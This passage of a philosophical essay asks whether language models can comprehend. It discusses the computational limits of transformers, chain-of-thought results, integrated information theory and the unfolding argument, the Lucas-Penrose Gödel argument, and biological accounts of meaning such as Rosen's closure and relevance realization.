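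The networks behind almost all current language models are called transformers, and they have a second source of non-linearity in attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give the usual formula. The network calculates a score for each token it can draw on, and the softmax function turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into weights:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

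Scores of 2 and 0 give weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. Doubling the scores to 4 and 0 gives about 0.98 and 0.02, so the weights do not double.

Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, accepts that networks with several layers can learn non-linear functions, but objects to the space in which these functions operate. A network represents things as points in ordinary Euclidean space, which is linear and continuous, whereas things in the world are often discrete or vague. We can measure the distance between any two points, but Bishop asks what the natural ordering of "banana" and "door" would be. He concludes that classical neural networks suit only numerical data in which distance can reflect how the items are related.

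The exclusive-or formula is a small counterexample. It is continuous, yet it gives exactly the right answer in all four cases of a discrete problem. It also gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same answer, although (0, 0) is closer to (0, 1) and (1, 0), which get the opposite answer. So a network that represents things as points does not have to treat nearby points alike. Bishop may still be right that training often fails to find suitable functions for messy data, but the linearity of the space does not show this.

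This version of the objection fails because language models are not linear functions. But non-linearity is not enough for comprehension, since two neurons that compute exclusive-or are also non-linear, and nobody thinks they comprehend anything.

### What one forward pass can do

A transformer takes rather few steps in sequence within a single forward pass, although a chatbot produces its answer one token after another, which may be why people think of it as a step-by-step machine. Each layer processes all the tokens at the same time, and only the layers have to run in sequence. Engineers choose the number of layers, or depth, before training, and it stays the same regardless of the text's length or the question's difficulty.

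This matters for problems in which each step depends on the last. One example is finding the final order of five different-coloured balls in a row after a long list of instructions such as "swap the first and the fourth". You would normally carry out the swaps one at a time, but a network with 32 layers cannot do that if there are 1,000 swaps.

Computer scientists study such limits with circuits, which consist of gates that take in zeros and ones and output a zero or a one. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate swaps 0 and 1. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path from input to output.

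The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow, but no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Roughly, these are problems that a large enough team could solve in a fixed number of rounds, with everybody working at once. One example is deciding which of two candidates got more votes.

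Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a single forward pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that the precision of the network's numbers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length, for example from about 10 bits for 1,000 tokens to about 20 bits for a million. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far higher than is used in practice.

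Kolaitis and Sengupta explain the basic idea of such proofs. For each part of a layer, one designs a small circuit of fixed depth that does the same job. Attention requires averaging over many tokens, which takes majority gates. Because the number of layers is fixed, joining the small circuits together produces a circuit of fixed depth.

The theorem places transformers' abilities within TC⁰, but computer scientists are less sure which problems lie outside it. They widely believe that the five-balls problem does, and also graph connectivity, the problem of telling from a list of two-way roads whether one can drive from one town to another. But nobody has proved either. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC⁰ might even equal P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows like a fixed power of the input's length. *Let Me Think!* (2025) therefore treats the theorem as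 evidence, not proof, that a single pass cannot solve connectivity in general.

Merrill and Sabharwal also emphasize that such limits apply only to large enough inputs and mostly to exact solutions. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025), they calculate how large the inputs must be for two types of problem, connectivity and recognizing regular languages. The second type covers anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do in one pass through a sequence. Tracking the five balls is an example, since they have only 120 possible orders.

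| Depth | Longest sequence for regular languages | Largest graph for connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 32 layers | 107 symbols | 128 points |
| 80 layers | about 440,000 symbols | about 2.1 billion points |

These figures imply that four more layers double the length of the sequence a network can handle, and two more layers double the size of the graph. A few extra layers make this much difference because steps can be combined in pairs. Two successive swaps equal one rearrangement of the balls, and two such rearrangements equal another. Eight swaps therefore take three rounds of combining instead of eight steps, and about a thousand swaps take ten rounds.

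Merrill and Sabharwal's calculation shows that suitable weights exist, under slightly idealized assumptions about attention, but not that training will find them. In their experiments, however, networks needed close to the depth the theory predicts to learn hard regular languages.

A sceptic who says that greater scale cannot help with these problems would be partly right. Adding more units to each layer of a shallow network is a very inefficient way to handle longer sequences, because the width would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the length if the usual conjectures hold. Making the network deeper works much better. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the weakness comes from the same property that makes large models practical to train, since doing most of the work in parallel leaves few steps that can be done in sequence. They describe this idea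 as speculative.

### Writing the steps down

The limits on a single forward pass do not apply to a model that uses a chain of thought, which is intermediate text the model generates and then processes along with the question. Each new token requires another forward pass, so a fixed network can take as many sequential steps as it writes tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal explicitly excluded this case from their first theorem.

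Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that merely telling a model to think step by step improved its answers, and so did showing it examples that contained incorrect reasoning. This suggests that the intermediate text helps partly by giving the model more steps, not only by supplying information. They proved that a transformer with T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can.

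They also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after division, which networks can do in parallel. The other three seem to need steps in sequence: rearranging objects repeatedly, as with the five balls; working out the output of a circuit; and iterated squaring, which means repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder. Starting from 2 and dividing by 11, for example, one gets 4, then 5 (from 16), then 3 (from 25), then 9. On these three tasks, networks that answered immediately needed many layers or failed. Networks that used a chain of thought needed only a small number of layers to succeed.

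How much a chain of thought adds depends on its length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, express this as

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME*(t² + n²).

Here TIME(t) is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, and CoT(t) is the class that a transformer can solve with t intermediate tokens. The star means that the formula ignores logarithmic factors. The left half means that a transformer can do the work of a Turing machine with about one token per step, so a calculation of 10,000 steps takes about 10,000 tokens. The right half means that a Turing machine can do whatever the transformer does, in time that grows roughly with the square of the chain's length.

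If the chain of thought grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, or about 20 tokens for an input of a million, it adds very little to what a transformer can compute. If it grows in proportion to the input, the transformer can recognize every regular language. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

The transformer in the proof has no tape, so it uses the chain of tokens as its memory. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it writes and the direction it moves. Suppose the head starts on square 0 and moves right, right and left. Adding up the moves (1 + 1 − 1) gives its current position, square 1. The transformer then finds the most recent step at which the head was on that square and retrieves the symbol the machine wrote there.

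Most of these constructions use idealized attention, in which only the highest-scoring tokens count. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can also carry out any algorithm, given a suitable encoding of the tokens' relative positions and an unlimited chain of thought. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes transformers that can simulate t steps of a Turing machine with a depth that grows only with the logarithm of t.

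Real models have limited text to work with, but laptops have limited memory and people still treat them as general-purpose computers. The extra steps also don't have to be text. A looped transformer runs the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), such a network can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, using as many repetitions as the chain has steps.

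So the theorems about single passes give no reason to think that any particular ordinary computation is impossible for language models as a class, but they explain why a model may fail at a problem if it has to answer at once and succeed if it can work through it.

### Theorems and conjectures

Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments about language models into five types, according to the limit they claim. Some sceptics say that no algorithm can produce language as people do, or that any algorithm that could would take far too long. Others say that no realistic amount of data would be enough to learn language, or that language models cannot represent the necessary functions. Still others deny that human language is a computational process.

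Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many arguments are about learning from data, even if they sound like claims about what a network could ever represent. Many critics say, for example, that language models lack a model of the world. Large enough networks can in principle represent very many things, so he thinks the question is whether training on text would produce such a model. Nobody has proved that it could not.

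The phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues coined in 2021, shows how a theorem and a conjecture can get mixed up. Guerzhoy takes the phrase to compare language models to n-gram models, which predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. An n-gram model provably cannot add arbitrarily long whole numbers, because the numbers may be longer than the text it uses. But the comparison between language models and n-gram models is only an analogy, not a theorem.

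In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues published what they presented as a proof that machine learning could not produce human-level intelligence in practice. Guerzhoy replies that they instead proved that, if standard conjectures hold, there are functions that machine learning systems cannot learn from examples, even though a computer could generate the examples quickly. To reach the stronger conclusion, they would have to show that human language is one of these functions.

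Guerzhoy also doubts that materialists should rely on the conjectures. The most famous is that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, such as large Sudoku puzzles, cannot be solved quickly. A physical process on Earth produced people who use language. If no physical process could do this efficiently, Guerzhoy argues, then either P equals NP or people exist only because of an extremely unlikely accident.

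This is a good reply to the claim that the task is impossible for any physical process. It is less helpful for estimating what engineers can do, because evolution had a whole planet and billions of years, and a process that is efficient in theory may still be far too slow for a data centre.

In Guerzhoy's categories, Landgrebe and Smith's argument that training data never cover human behaviour is mainly about learning from data. Their argument that symbols have meaning only for observers is of the fifth type. Theorems about circuits don't support either argument.

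### One-way flow

Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a pass is linear in the third sense. The brain, by contrast, has many feedback connections. Some scientists think this difference determines which systems are conscious.

The best-known theory of this kind is integrated information theory (IIT), which holds that consciousness depends on how the parts of a physical system act on one another, or its "cause-effect structure". *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) states that a purely feedforward system, one without feedback, cannot support such a structure and so cannot be conscious, whereas a system with feedback can. The paper also states that feedforward systems can behave exactly like conscious ones, and it describes three systems that count coins equally well but have different internal structures.

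A simple example shows how to remove feedback without changing behaviour. Suppose a unit stores a 0 and, for each new input, replaces the stored number with the exclusive-or of that number and the input. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, it stores 1, then 1, then 0. The final 0 means that the number of ones was even. An engineer could instead build three copies of the unit in a row, each passing its result to the next. This "unfolded" system gives the same answers for any three inputs but has no feedback. However, it must grow by one copy for each further input.

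Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, turned this fact against IIT and similar theories. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- Researchers test theories of consciousness by what their subjects say and do.
- For any system with feedback, there is a feedforward system that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
- According to IIT, the first system may be conscious but the second is not.
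- The two would say and do the same things in every experiment.
- So no experiment of this kind could confirm that they differ in consciousness.

They conclude that theories such as IIT are either false or outside science. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) similarly argues that the physical process that supposedly produces consciousness need not be accompanied by any particular behaviour, so researchers cannot test the theory's predictions directly.

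Defenders of IIT can reject the first premise because researchers also measure activity inside the brain, and an unfolded brain would look very different on a scan. But researchers learned which patterns of brain activity go with consciousness mainly by asking people what they experienced. The two sides dispute whether researchers are justified in using those patterns to judge a system that gives the same reports but lacks the patterns.

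*First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022) adds that IIT makes consciousness epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effects. If so, consciousness would not cause people to say that they are conscious, and we could not trust their reports. Yet IIT's supporters derive its axioms from people's own experience. This is a serious problem for the theory, although it does not show that feedback is irrelevant to consciousness.

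Even if IIT is correct, a diagram of a language model's network is not enough to work out what the theory implies about it. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes feedback in an algorithm from feedback in a physical system. On some theories, it may be enough for the algorithm to reuse its earlier results, as a model with a chain of thought does. IIT concerns the physical system, here the computer. Computer memory circuits contain feedback whatever program is running, so one would have to analyse the chips. IIT might still imply that the chips are not conscious, but the reason would be the same whether they were running a language model or a spreadsheet.

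IIT gives a reason, which the argument from complexity lacked, to connect one feature of complex systems with experience. This helps only if comprehension means a conscious grasp, because IIT's supporters grant that a system without feedback could comprehend if comprehension means an ability.

### Gödel's theorem and mathematical understanding

A more ambitious argument is that no algorithm, of any length or depth, could match human understanding. The philosopher J. R. Lucas proposed it in 1961, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed it in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). The argument starts from a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

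A formal system consists of axioms and exact rules for deriving theorems from them, so a computer could list all its theorems. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. For any such system F that includes enough arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G".

Suppose F proved G. F contains enough arithmetic to check that proof step by step, so it would also prove that F proves G. But that is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G. Since G is the statement that F does not prove G, G is then true.

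Lucas and Penrose apply this to the human mind. In outline, the argument is:

1. Suppose that an algorithm produces all the mathematical truths a person could ever come to know. Then these truths are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. F is consistent, since truths cannot contradict one another.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F does not prove its statement G, and G is true.
4. The person can follow this reasoning and so comes to know that G is true.
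5. So the person knows a mathematical truth that F does not prove, which contradicts the first step.
6. So no algorithm produces everything that a person can come to know in mathematics.

The main problem is the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. A suitable formal system can prove this conditional too, so the person has no advantage over F yet. To conclude that G is true, she must also know that F is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If F captures everything she can come to know, then she cannot know that F is consistent.

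She might not be able to simply see that F is consistent, because F would have to describe all the mathematical thinking she is capable of, and it might be as long and opaque as the weights of a large network. Mathematicians may feel sure that a short list of familiar axioms is consistent, but even experts have been wrong about short lists. The logician Gottlob Frege built a system from a handful of principles that seemed obvious to him, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it contained a contradiction.

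Lucas and Penrose can answer that mathematicians do know their methods are sound, since otherwise they would have no reason to trust any proof. If so, a person could know that her own methods, whatever they are, are consistent. But to conclude that G is true, she would also have to know that a particular program, F, describes those methods. F might describe them without her being able to find that out.

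People also face limits like Gödel's. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everybody else can see that it is true, but nobody concludes from this that Lucas understands less than they do.

A computer can also easily prove G if it uses a stronger system, such as F with the extra axiom that F is consistent. The stronger system has its own Gödel statement. So computers can go beyond any given system, just as people can. Lucas and Penrose need to show that a person can go beyond the system that describes her, and their argument does not show this.

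In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon likewise thinks the weak point of the Lucas-Penrose argument is the premise that people can know the Gödel statement of every consistent system. He adds that Landgrebe and Smith's argument neither needs the Lucas-Penrose argument nor supports it. People might have a mathematical ability that no computer has and still use only computable methods to cope with the weather and with one another.

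The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a different objection, which Šekrst and Skansi (2021) report in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* People decide that someone has a mind after exchanging a limited amount of information, say at most 10²⁰ bits. A lookup table like Block's that covered every such conversation would be finite, so an algorithm could use it. So nothing a person says in a lifetime can prove that she is doing something no algorithm could do.

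The table could not exist in practice, because an alphabet of 30 characters gives about 5 × 10¹⁴⁷ strings of 100 characters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Aaronson therefore advises Penrose to argue about efficiency instead of computability. A program small enough to exist would have to produce good replies without storing them all, and Aaronson thinks we could explain its success only by supposing that it learned, reasoned and used abstract representations. This supports the view that comprehension depends on a compact internal model, although someone who thinks comprehension must be conscious could still deny that such a program comprehends.

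Penrose's conclusion would also give the sceptic only limited support, because it applies to Turing machines, and a machine that used the right physics might escape it. According to Guerzhoy, Penrose allows that human thought may be a computational process in a wider sense, but one that no Turing machine can carry out. A language model that proved new theorems would not refute Penrose, however, because a computer could eventually find any formal proof by trying all possible ones.

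### Steps and comprehension

A person can understand a problem and still need many steps to solve it. Someone who understands what it means to swap two balls may lose track of five balls after a dozen swaps. Neurons take several milliseconds to respond, so anything a person grasps in half a second takes at most about a hundred sequential steps, which is roughly comparable to the number of layers in a large transformer. For harder problems, both people and transformers can write down intermediate results.

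Many steps do not guarantee comprehension either. A pocket calculator takes many steps to compute a square root without comprehending anything about squares.

If comprehension means an ability, the theorems about transformers are slightly relevant to it, because they limit which questions a network can answer in one pass. They would matter more if most questions needed very long chains of dependent steps. Explaining why an arch stands doesn't need such a chain, since the formula for its thrust takes only a few multiplications and a division.

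If comprehension requires an internal model, a network's fixed depth does not prevent it from having one, but does limit how far it can work out the model's consequences in one pass. Someone who knows the rules of chess has an accurate model of how the pieces move, even if she can think only three moves ahead. Whether a network's weights contain a model of arches, chess or anything else depends on what training produced, which we can't determine from a theorem about depth.

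## Does comprehension require a living organism?

Theoretical biologists have distinguished organisms from machines in another way. On their view, an organism is complex because it makes and repairs the parts that keep it going, not because it is unpredictable or takes many steps to calculate. A storm does not make or repair its own parts, and neither does a neural network, whose chips come from a factory and whose weights come from a training program that engineers run. If comprehension depends on this kind of organization, giving a network a thousand times as many weights would not bring it closer to comprehending.

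### Rosen's loop

The idea comes largely from the American biologist Robert Rosen, who set it out in *Life Itself* (1991). Rosen called a system simple if all its models can be computed, and complex otherwise. To show that organisms are complex, he asked which of their components produce which others.

He borrowed two of Aristotle's terms. The material cause of a loaf of bread is the flour, and its efficient cause is the baker. A system is closed to efficient causation if it produces all of its own efficient causes, though matter and energy can still come in from outside. A bakery is not closed, because its oven came from a factory. A living cell takes in sugar, but it builds its own enzymes, the proteins that speed up its chemical reactions.

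Rosen's model of an organism is the metabolism-repair system:

food (A) → the cell's substances (B) → metabolism (f) → repair (Φ)

Each arrow needs something to carry it out. Metabolism, f, turns food into the cell's substances. Repair, Φ, uses those substances to rebuild f, and a further process, β, uses f to rebuild Φ. But β also seems to need something to rebuild it, which would itself need something to rebuild it, and so on without end.

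Rosen stopped the series by finding β among the cell's own substances. Suppose two different repair processes never produce the same f from the same substance b. Then b and f together determine the repair process Φ, so b can serve as β. Similarly, if a rule multiplies by a fixed number and turns 3 into 12, the number must be 4.

This last step is further from chemistry than the others, because working out which rule turned 3 into 12 is an inference, whereas a cell has to build its repair machinery out of matter. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, prefer Hofmeyr's newer version, which uses processes that biologists can identify in a cell. The cell makes its components, maintains the internal conditions in which they assemble, and moves substances through its membrane. None of these processes can start unless the others are already running, which is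 presumably why every cell that we know of comes from another cell.

Jaeger and colleagues restate Rosen's definition to say that a system is complex if it contains at least one cycle of parts that make one another. Cells and organisms qualify, and so do ecologies and economies, because they contain organisms. Candle flames and hurricanes don't qualify, because they organize themselves but don't manufacture themselves. This gives the sceptic a clear boundary between complex systems and all others, which most definitions of complexity don't provide.

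But if the loop defines complexity, it no longer follows from the definition that complex systems escape computation. Somebody has to prove it.

### Can a computer model the loop?

Jaeger and colleagues call this claim Rosen's most famous conjecture, though they also say he showed it rigorously. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, treat it as proven. They rely on Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie, who reworked the proof and concluded that closure is all or nothing, so adding mechanical parts one at a time cannot produce it. They compare this to approximating a curve with short straight lines, which can get as close as one likes without making the curve straight.

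Other researchers disagree. Chu and Ho have criticized Rosen's proof, and Mossio, Longo and Stewart have proposed computable models of closure. Longo also worked with Buiatti to define biological complexity by its interacting levels, so one can accept that closure is computable without thinking that organisms are merely complicated.

Circular dependence is not an obstacle in itself. In the equations x = y/2 + 3 and y = x/2 + 3, each number depends on the other, yet a computer can solve them by starting with x = 0 and calculating each number from the other in turn. This gives y = 3, x = 4.5, y = 5.25, x = 5.625 and so on, until both numbers settle at 6.

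Rosen's loop is harder because its members are functions that produce other functions. Programs can do this too. In the lambda calculus, a notation for computation with the same power as Turing machines, a function can take any function as its input, including itself. Let F be any recipe for turning one program into another, and define

W(x) = F(x(x)).

Putting W in place of x gives W(W) = F(W(W)). So the program X = W(W) satisfies X = F(X), meaning that applying the recipe to X produces X. A computer can therefore handle at least some circular definitions, in which a function helps to define itself. The equation doesn't guarantee that X will finish running, or that any particular F describes a cell.

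A defender of Rosen can point out that X does not make the processor it runs on. A simulated cell may rebuild its simulated enzymes, but it does not maintain the computer. This is true, but it means only that simulating a system that makes itself does not produce such a system. Rosen made a different claim, that no algorithm can fully describe one.

In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) make a similar distinction between a process that people can model by computation and a process that *is* a computation. They think a Turing machine can simulate a system of enzymes, at least to some level of accuracy. They also point out that proofs of undecidability, like the one for the halting problem, all depend on some kind of infinity, such as an endless tape or unlimited precision. So nobody has proved that any process in nature is undecidable.

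Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands do not therefore side with those who think the mind is a program. They report a proposal that no Turing machine can simulate Rosen's systems, and they assume that radioactive decay is evidence of something non-computable in nature. They mainly object that cognitive scientists have treated the limits of computation as the limits of cognition without arguing for it. They consider computable models a reasonable way to study cognition, provided nobody mistakes a successful description of cognition for cognition itself.

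Even if Rosen was right, his result would show only that algorithms fail to capture something about organisms. To extend the result to comprehension, one must also show that comprehension depends on what the algorithms leave out. Rosen offered one possible link in his theory of anticipation, in which an organism contains a model of itself and its surroundings and acts on the model's predictions. But Bishop and Nasuto accept that an economy or some AI networks could anticipate in this sense without being alive. Anticipation therefore does not tie comprehension to life, and later writers have looked for a stronger connection.

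### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, start from the uses of ordinary objects. A screwdriver tightens screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Nobody can list all its possible uses in advance, because they depend on what people will want to do and what other objects they will have.

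One use of an object also does not follow from another. An engine block makes a good paperweight because it is heavy, and it can crack a coconut because it has hard corners. A program that represents engine blocks only as heavy things will not work out that they can crack coconuts. Roli and colleagues accept that it could if it already had the facts that the block has hard corners and that coconuts are breakable, and a rule about hitting breakable things against corners. But they think an algorithm can only recombine what is in its starting categories, as a child can only combine Lego bricks in the ways the bricks allow. If the child also had a cutter and sticky tape, they could make things that a list of the bricks does not cover.

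They connect this with self-maintenance roughly as follows:

- An organism keeps itself going through its own processes.
- So some things are good or bad for it, and it has goals.
- To something with goals, objects are opportunities or obstacles.
- By discovering new opportunities, the organism finds new meaning in its surroundings.
- An algorithm does not maintain itself, so it has no goals and nothing matters to it.
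- So an algorithm cannot discover new meaning. It can only work out the consequences of categories it already has.

The screwdriver example supports this argument less than it seems to. Nobody can list all the sentences of English either, but a short set of rules generates endlessly many. People improvise without consulting a list of uses. Someone who wants to keep a door open looks for something stiff and thin enough to fit under it. A program that simulated shapes and forces could try the screwdriver there without having a category for wedges.

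Roli and colleagues could reply that the simulation would contain only the properties of the screwdriver that a programmer had put in. That is a real limit, but people also notice and know only some of an object's properties. They used pitchblende for centuries before anyone knew it was radioactive. Since the person and the simulation are both limited, we can't tell which will find more uses by counting the properties available to each.

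The premise about starting categories also fits a hand-written planning program better than a trained network. Engineers fix a language model's tokens and training objective, but they do not supply a category of things that crack coconuts. If the model has such a category, the category formed during training. Finding out whether such a model can go beyond its training text requires testing it on novel tasks.

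Roli and colleagues add that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so nothing it does comes from the history of its own organization. A LessWrong discussion, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, contains the reply that a language model's weights and the text it is processing are such a history. This is right if "history" means memory, but Roli and colleagues mean a history in which each state of the system helped to bring about the conditions for the next, as each state of a cell does. If so, their argument depends on self-maintenance, and the inability to list uses adds little to it.

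### Relevance

Jaeger and colleagues extend the argument from using objects to noticing what matters. A hotel guest who smells smoke looks for the exits and ignores the pattern of the carpet. Her situation has an indefinite number of features, and she has to pick out the important ones before she can reason about them. Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realization, and say that organisms need it because they live in a "large world" where few problems are already well defined. A chess program operates in a small world, where irrelevant features such as the colour of the table have already been excluded.

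They argue that no algorithm could pick out the relevant features. To search for them, it would first have to determine where to search, which is another question about relevance and would require another search, and so on forever. Rules of thumb don't help, because choosing a rule requires first recognizing what kind of situation it is.

Jaeger and colleagues argue that organisms can determine what is relevant because they have a goal that comes from their own organization, which is to stay alive. Whatever helps or threatens that goal is relevant. On their account, the goal matters to an organism because it can die, and a system that could not be destroyed or damaged would have no reason to act.

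Jaeger and colleagues' simplest example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from poison. It has no awareness or intentions, and its reactions are habits inherited from ancestors whose reactions kept them alive. Even so, they say that it distinguishes good from bad and acts on an expected outcome. In their view, animal cognition elaborates this basic ability, and this links metabolism to making sense of the world.

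But the bacterium also shows how an algorithm could avoid the endless series of searches. It has receptors for a few substances, and its chemistry determines how it responds to them, so it does not search for what is relevant. A trained network can avoid the series in the same way, since attention weighs all the earlier tokens without first searching for things to consider. The network's way of selecting comes from training, as the bacterium's comes from evolution.

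Jaeger and colleagues say that even flexible forms of machine learning depend on a frame supplied from outside, whereas the bacterium's reactions serve the bacterium. This difference is real, but it concerns whose interests the selection serves, and a system can be good at detecting what matters to someone else. For example, a guide dog learns which kerbs and cars matter to its owner, and it learns to notice branches at the owner's head height that would never touch the dog.

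Jaeger and colleagues also compare their claim to Gödel's theorem, since they think no formal theory could capture everything that might be relevant to a limited being. They may well be right, but organisms can't always tell what is relevant either. Jaeger and colleagues note that, outside the laboratory, a sugar gradient doesn't always lead to food. An algorithm could therefore lack a complete theory of relevance and still do as well as a bacterium or a person.

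Cognitive scientists have proposed computational accounts of relevance. In predictive processing, for example, an agent constantly compares what it expects with what it senses, and gives more weight to signals it can predict well. Jaeger and colleagues do not reject such accounts, but criticize them for presupposing an agent with goals without explaining where the goals come from. Jaeger still regards the ability to judge which problems are worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI, according to the notes to Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026).

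### Does staying alive create meaning?

One can accept everything biologists say about self-maintenance and still ask how it gives rise to meaning. In *Strange (mental) machines*, Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands raise this question as a challenge to enactivism, a school of cognitive science that explains the mind through the activity of living bodies. Some enactivists say that a simple organism makes sense of its surroundings by evaluating how they affect its survival, which raises the question of how it carries out the evaluation.

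If reliable changes in an organism's chemistry are enough for comprehension, they form a mechanism from inputs to outputs that one can describe computationally. If the organism must also judge what those changes mean, that judgment requires a further evaluation, and so on without end. Jaeger and colleagues use a similar regress to argue against algorithms. If the organism judges the changes through some kind of experience, enactivists need to explain where that experience comes from.

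People who start from the same biology disagree about the answer. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term "autopoiesis" for the way a system such as a cell continually produces the components that produce it. Some of their successors conclude that living things find meaning in the world simply by striving to survive. Others, the radical enactivists, think that a simple organism's behaviour merely matches its surroundings, much as a tree's rings match past conditions. In their view, a fly can avoid an obstacle without the obstacle meaning anything to it. Still others hold that the purposes of simple organisms are an illusion and that meaning appeared only much later, with language.

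This disagreement matters to the sceptic because all three groups accept that organisms maintain themselves. Getting from self-maintenance to meaning must therefore require something beyond the biology they agree on.

Artificial life, the attempt to reproduce features of living things in programs, robots or chemicals, raises the same difficulty. Varela and his colleagues used Bittorio, a simple cellular automaton arranged in a ring. According to Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands, it switches between two stable patterns when it receives certain sequences from outside, which lets it distinguish odd sequences from even ones. Varela and his colleagues counted it as autonomous because its own organization determines which events affect it and how, but they said it obviously has no meaningful experience. Bittorio does not make its own parts, so it is not closed in Rosen's sense, but it shows that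 responding selectively to one's surroundings falls far short of comprehending them.

Dodig-Crnkovic (2014), in *Modeling Life as Cognitive Info-Computation*, agrees with Maturana and Varela that living is a process of cognition, but regards that process as computation. She describes colonies of bacteria that exchange chemical signals and change their organization after encountering antibiotics, and treats each colony as a network of networks of programs. However, she defines computation as any information processing, and says that modelling life requires more than the traditional Turing machine. She also considers chemical processes essential to the human nervous system. Her disagreement with Jaeger is therefore partly about what "computation" means, and her view does not imply that an ordinary computer could comprehend.

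### Metabolism and something at stake

Bishop and Nasuto are mainly concerned with consciousness, but they also deny that computation alone gives a system understanding. They use an idea from the philosopher Mark Bickhard to explain how a living body could give its internal states meaning. On Bickhard's account, whether a representation is correct depends on whether acting on it helps the system maintain itself. A bacterium whose receptors lead it into poison has made a mistake by its own standard, regardless of what any observer thinks.

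Bickhard's account works well for food and poison, but much less well for most of what people understand. Being wrong about the distance to the Andromeda galaxy does not affect a person's metabolism. A false belief can also benefit the person who holds it, as when a patient recovers better because he underestimates how ill he is. The account would need many further steps to explain why he is still mistaken.

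Bishop and Nasuto apply their view to what they call tin-can robots. Such a robot has sensors and motors, but engineers made and assembled all its parts, and it has no interest in its own survival. If the robot would permanently lose its memory when its battery ran flat, and it always returned to its charger in time, it would in a sense have something to lose. Bishop and Nasuto would presumably still deny that it has a real stake, because it does not produce itself. Their argument therefore depends on self-production, not just vulnerability.

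It is hard to say which kind of self-production Bishop and Nasuto's argument requires. A person with a pacemaker depends on a part that her body neither made nor can repair, and she understands as much as she did before. Bishop and Nasuto could answer that her cells still make themselves. But they also describe a robot that researchers controlled with living neurons from a rat's cortex, grown on a grid of electrodes. Those cells made themselves too, yet Bishop and Nasuto say the robot showed no evidence of understanding, and they attribute this to the lack of a whole living body around the neurons.

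Living cells are therefore not enough on their view, and the pacemaker suggests that a body need not make all its own working parts. The robot may instead have failed because neurons in a dish lack the wiring of a rat's brain. We can't tell from the experiment whether the missing metabolism or the missing wiring caused the failure.

Bishop and Nasuto's best evidence that life and learning are closely related is *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism with no nervous system. It contracts when disturbed, but gradually stops if the disturbance is repeated, because chemical reactions alter the receptors on its surface. It can pass this change on to its daughter cells. Bishop and Nasuto say that these reactions are the learning itself and not a program for it. That seems right, but the fact that a living thing can learn without a brain doesn't show that only living things can learn.

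### Caring and comprehending

Perhaps a stake in one's own survival is necessary for caring about things but not for comprehending them. People who lose the will to live provide some evidence for this. Someone with severe depression may still be able to explain why an arch stands, even if she doesn't care whether she survives. A hunger striker understands the cause for which she is damaging her body. Defenders of the biological view can reply that both are still living organisms whose bodies work to keep them alive. But then the stake belongs to the body's chemistry and has little to do with what the person wants, and her wants were supposed to connect the stake with meaning.

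Caring helps people to understand. An engineer who will have to stand under a bridge is more likely to check its abutments, and a bored student may never learn how thrust depends on height. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that a machine would need a will to be motivated to understand the world is consistent with this. But motivation explains why someone looks for an answer, and two people with very different motives can understand the answer equally well once they have it.

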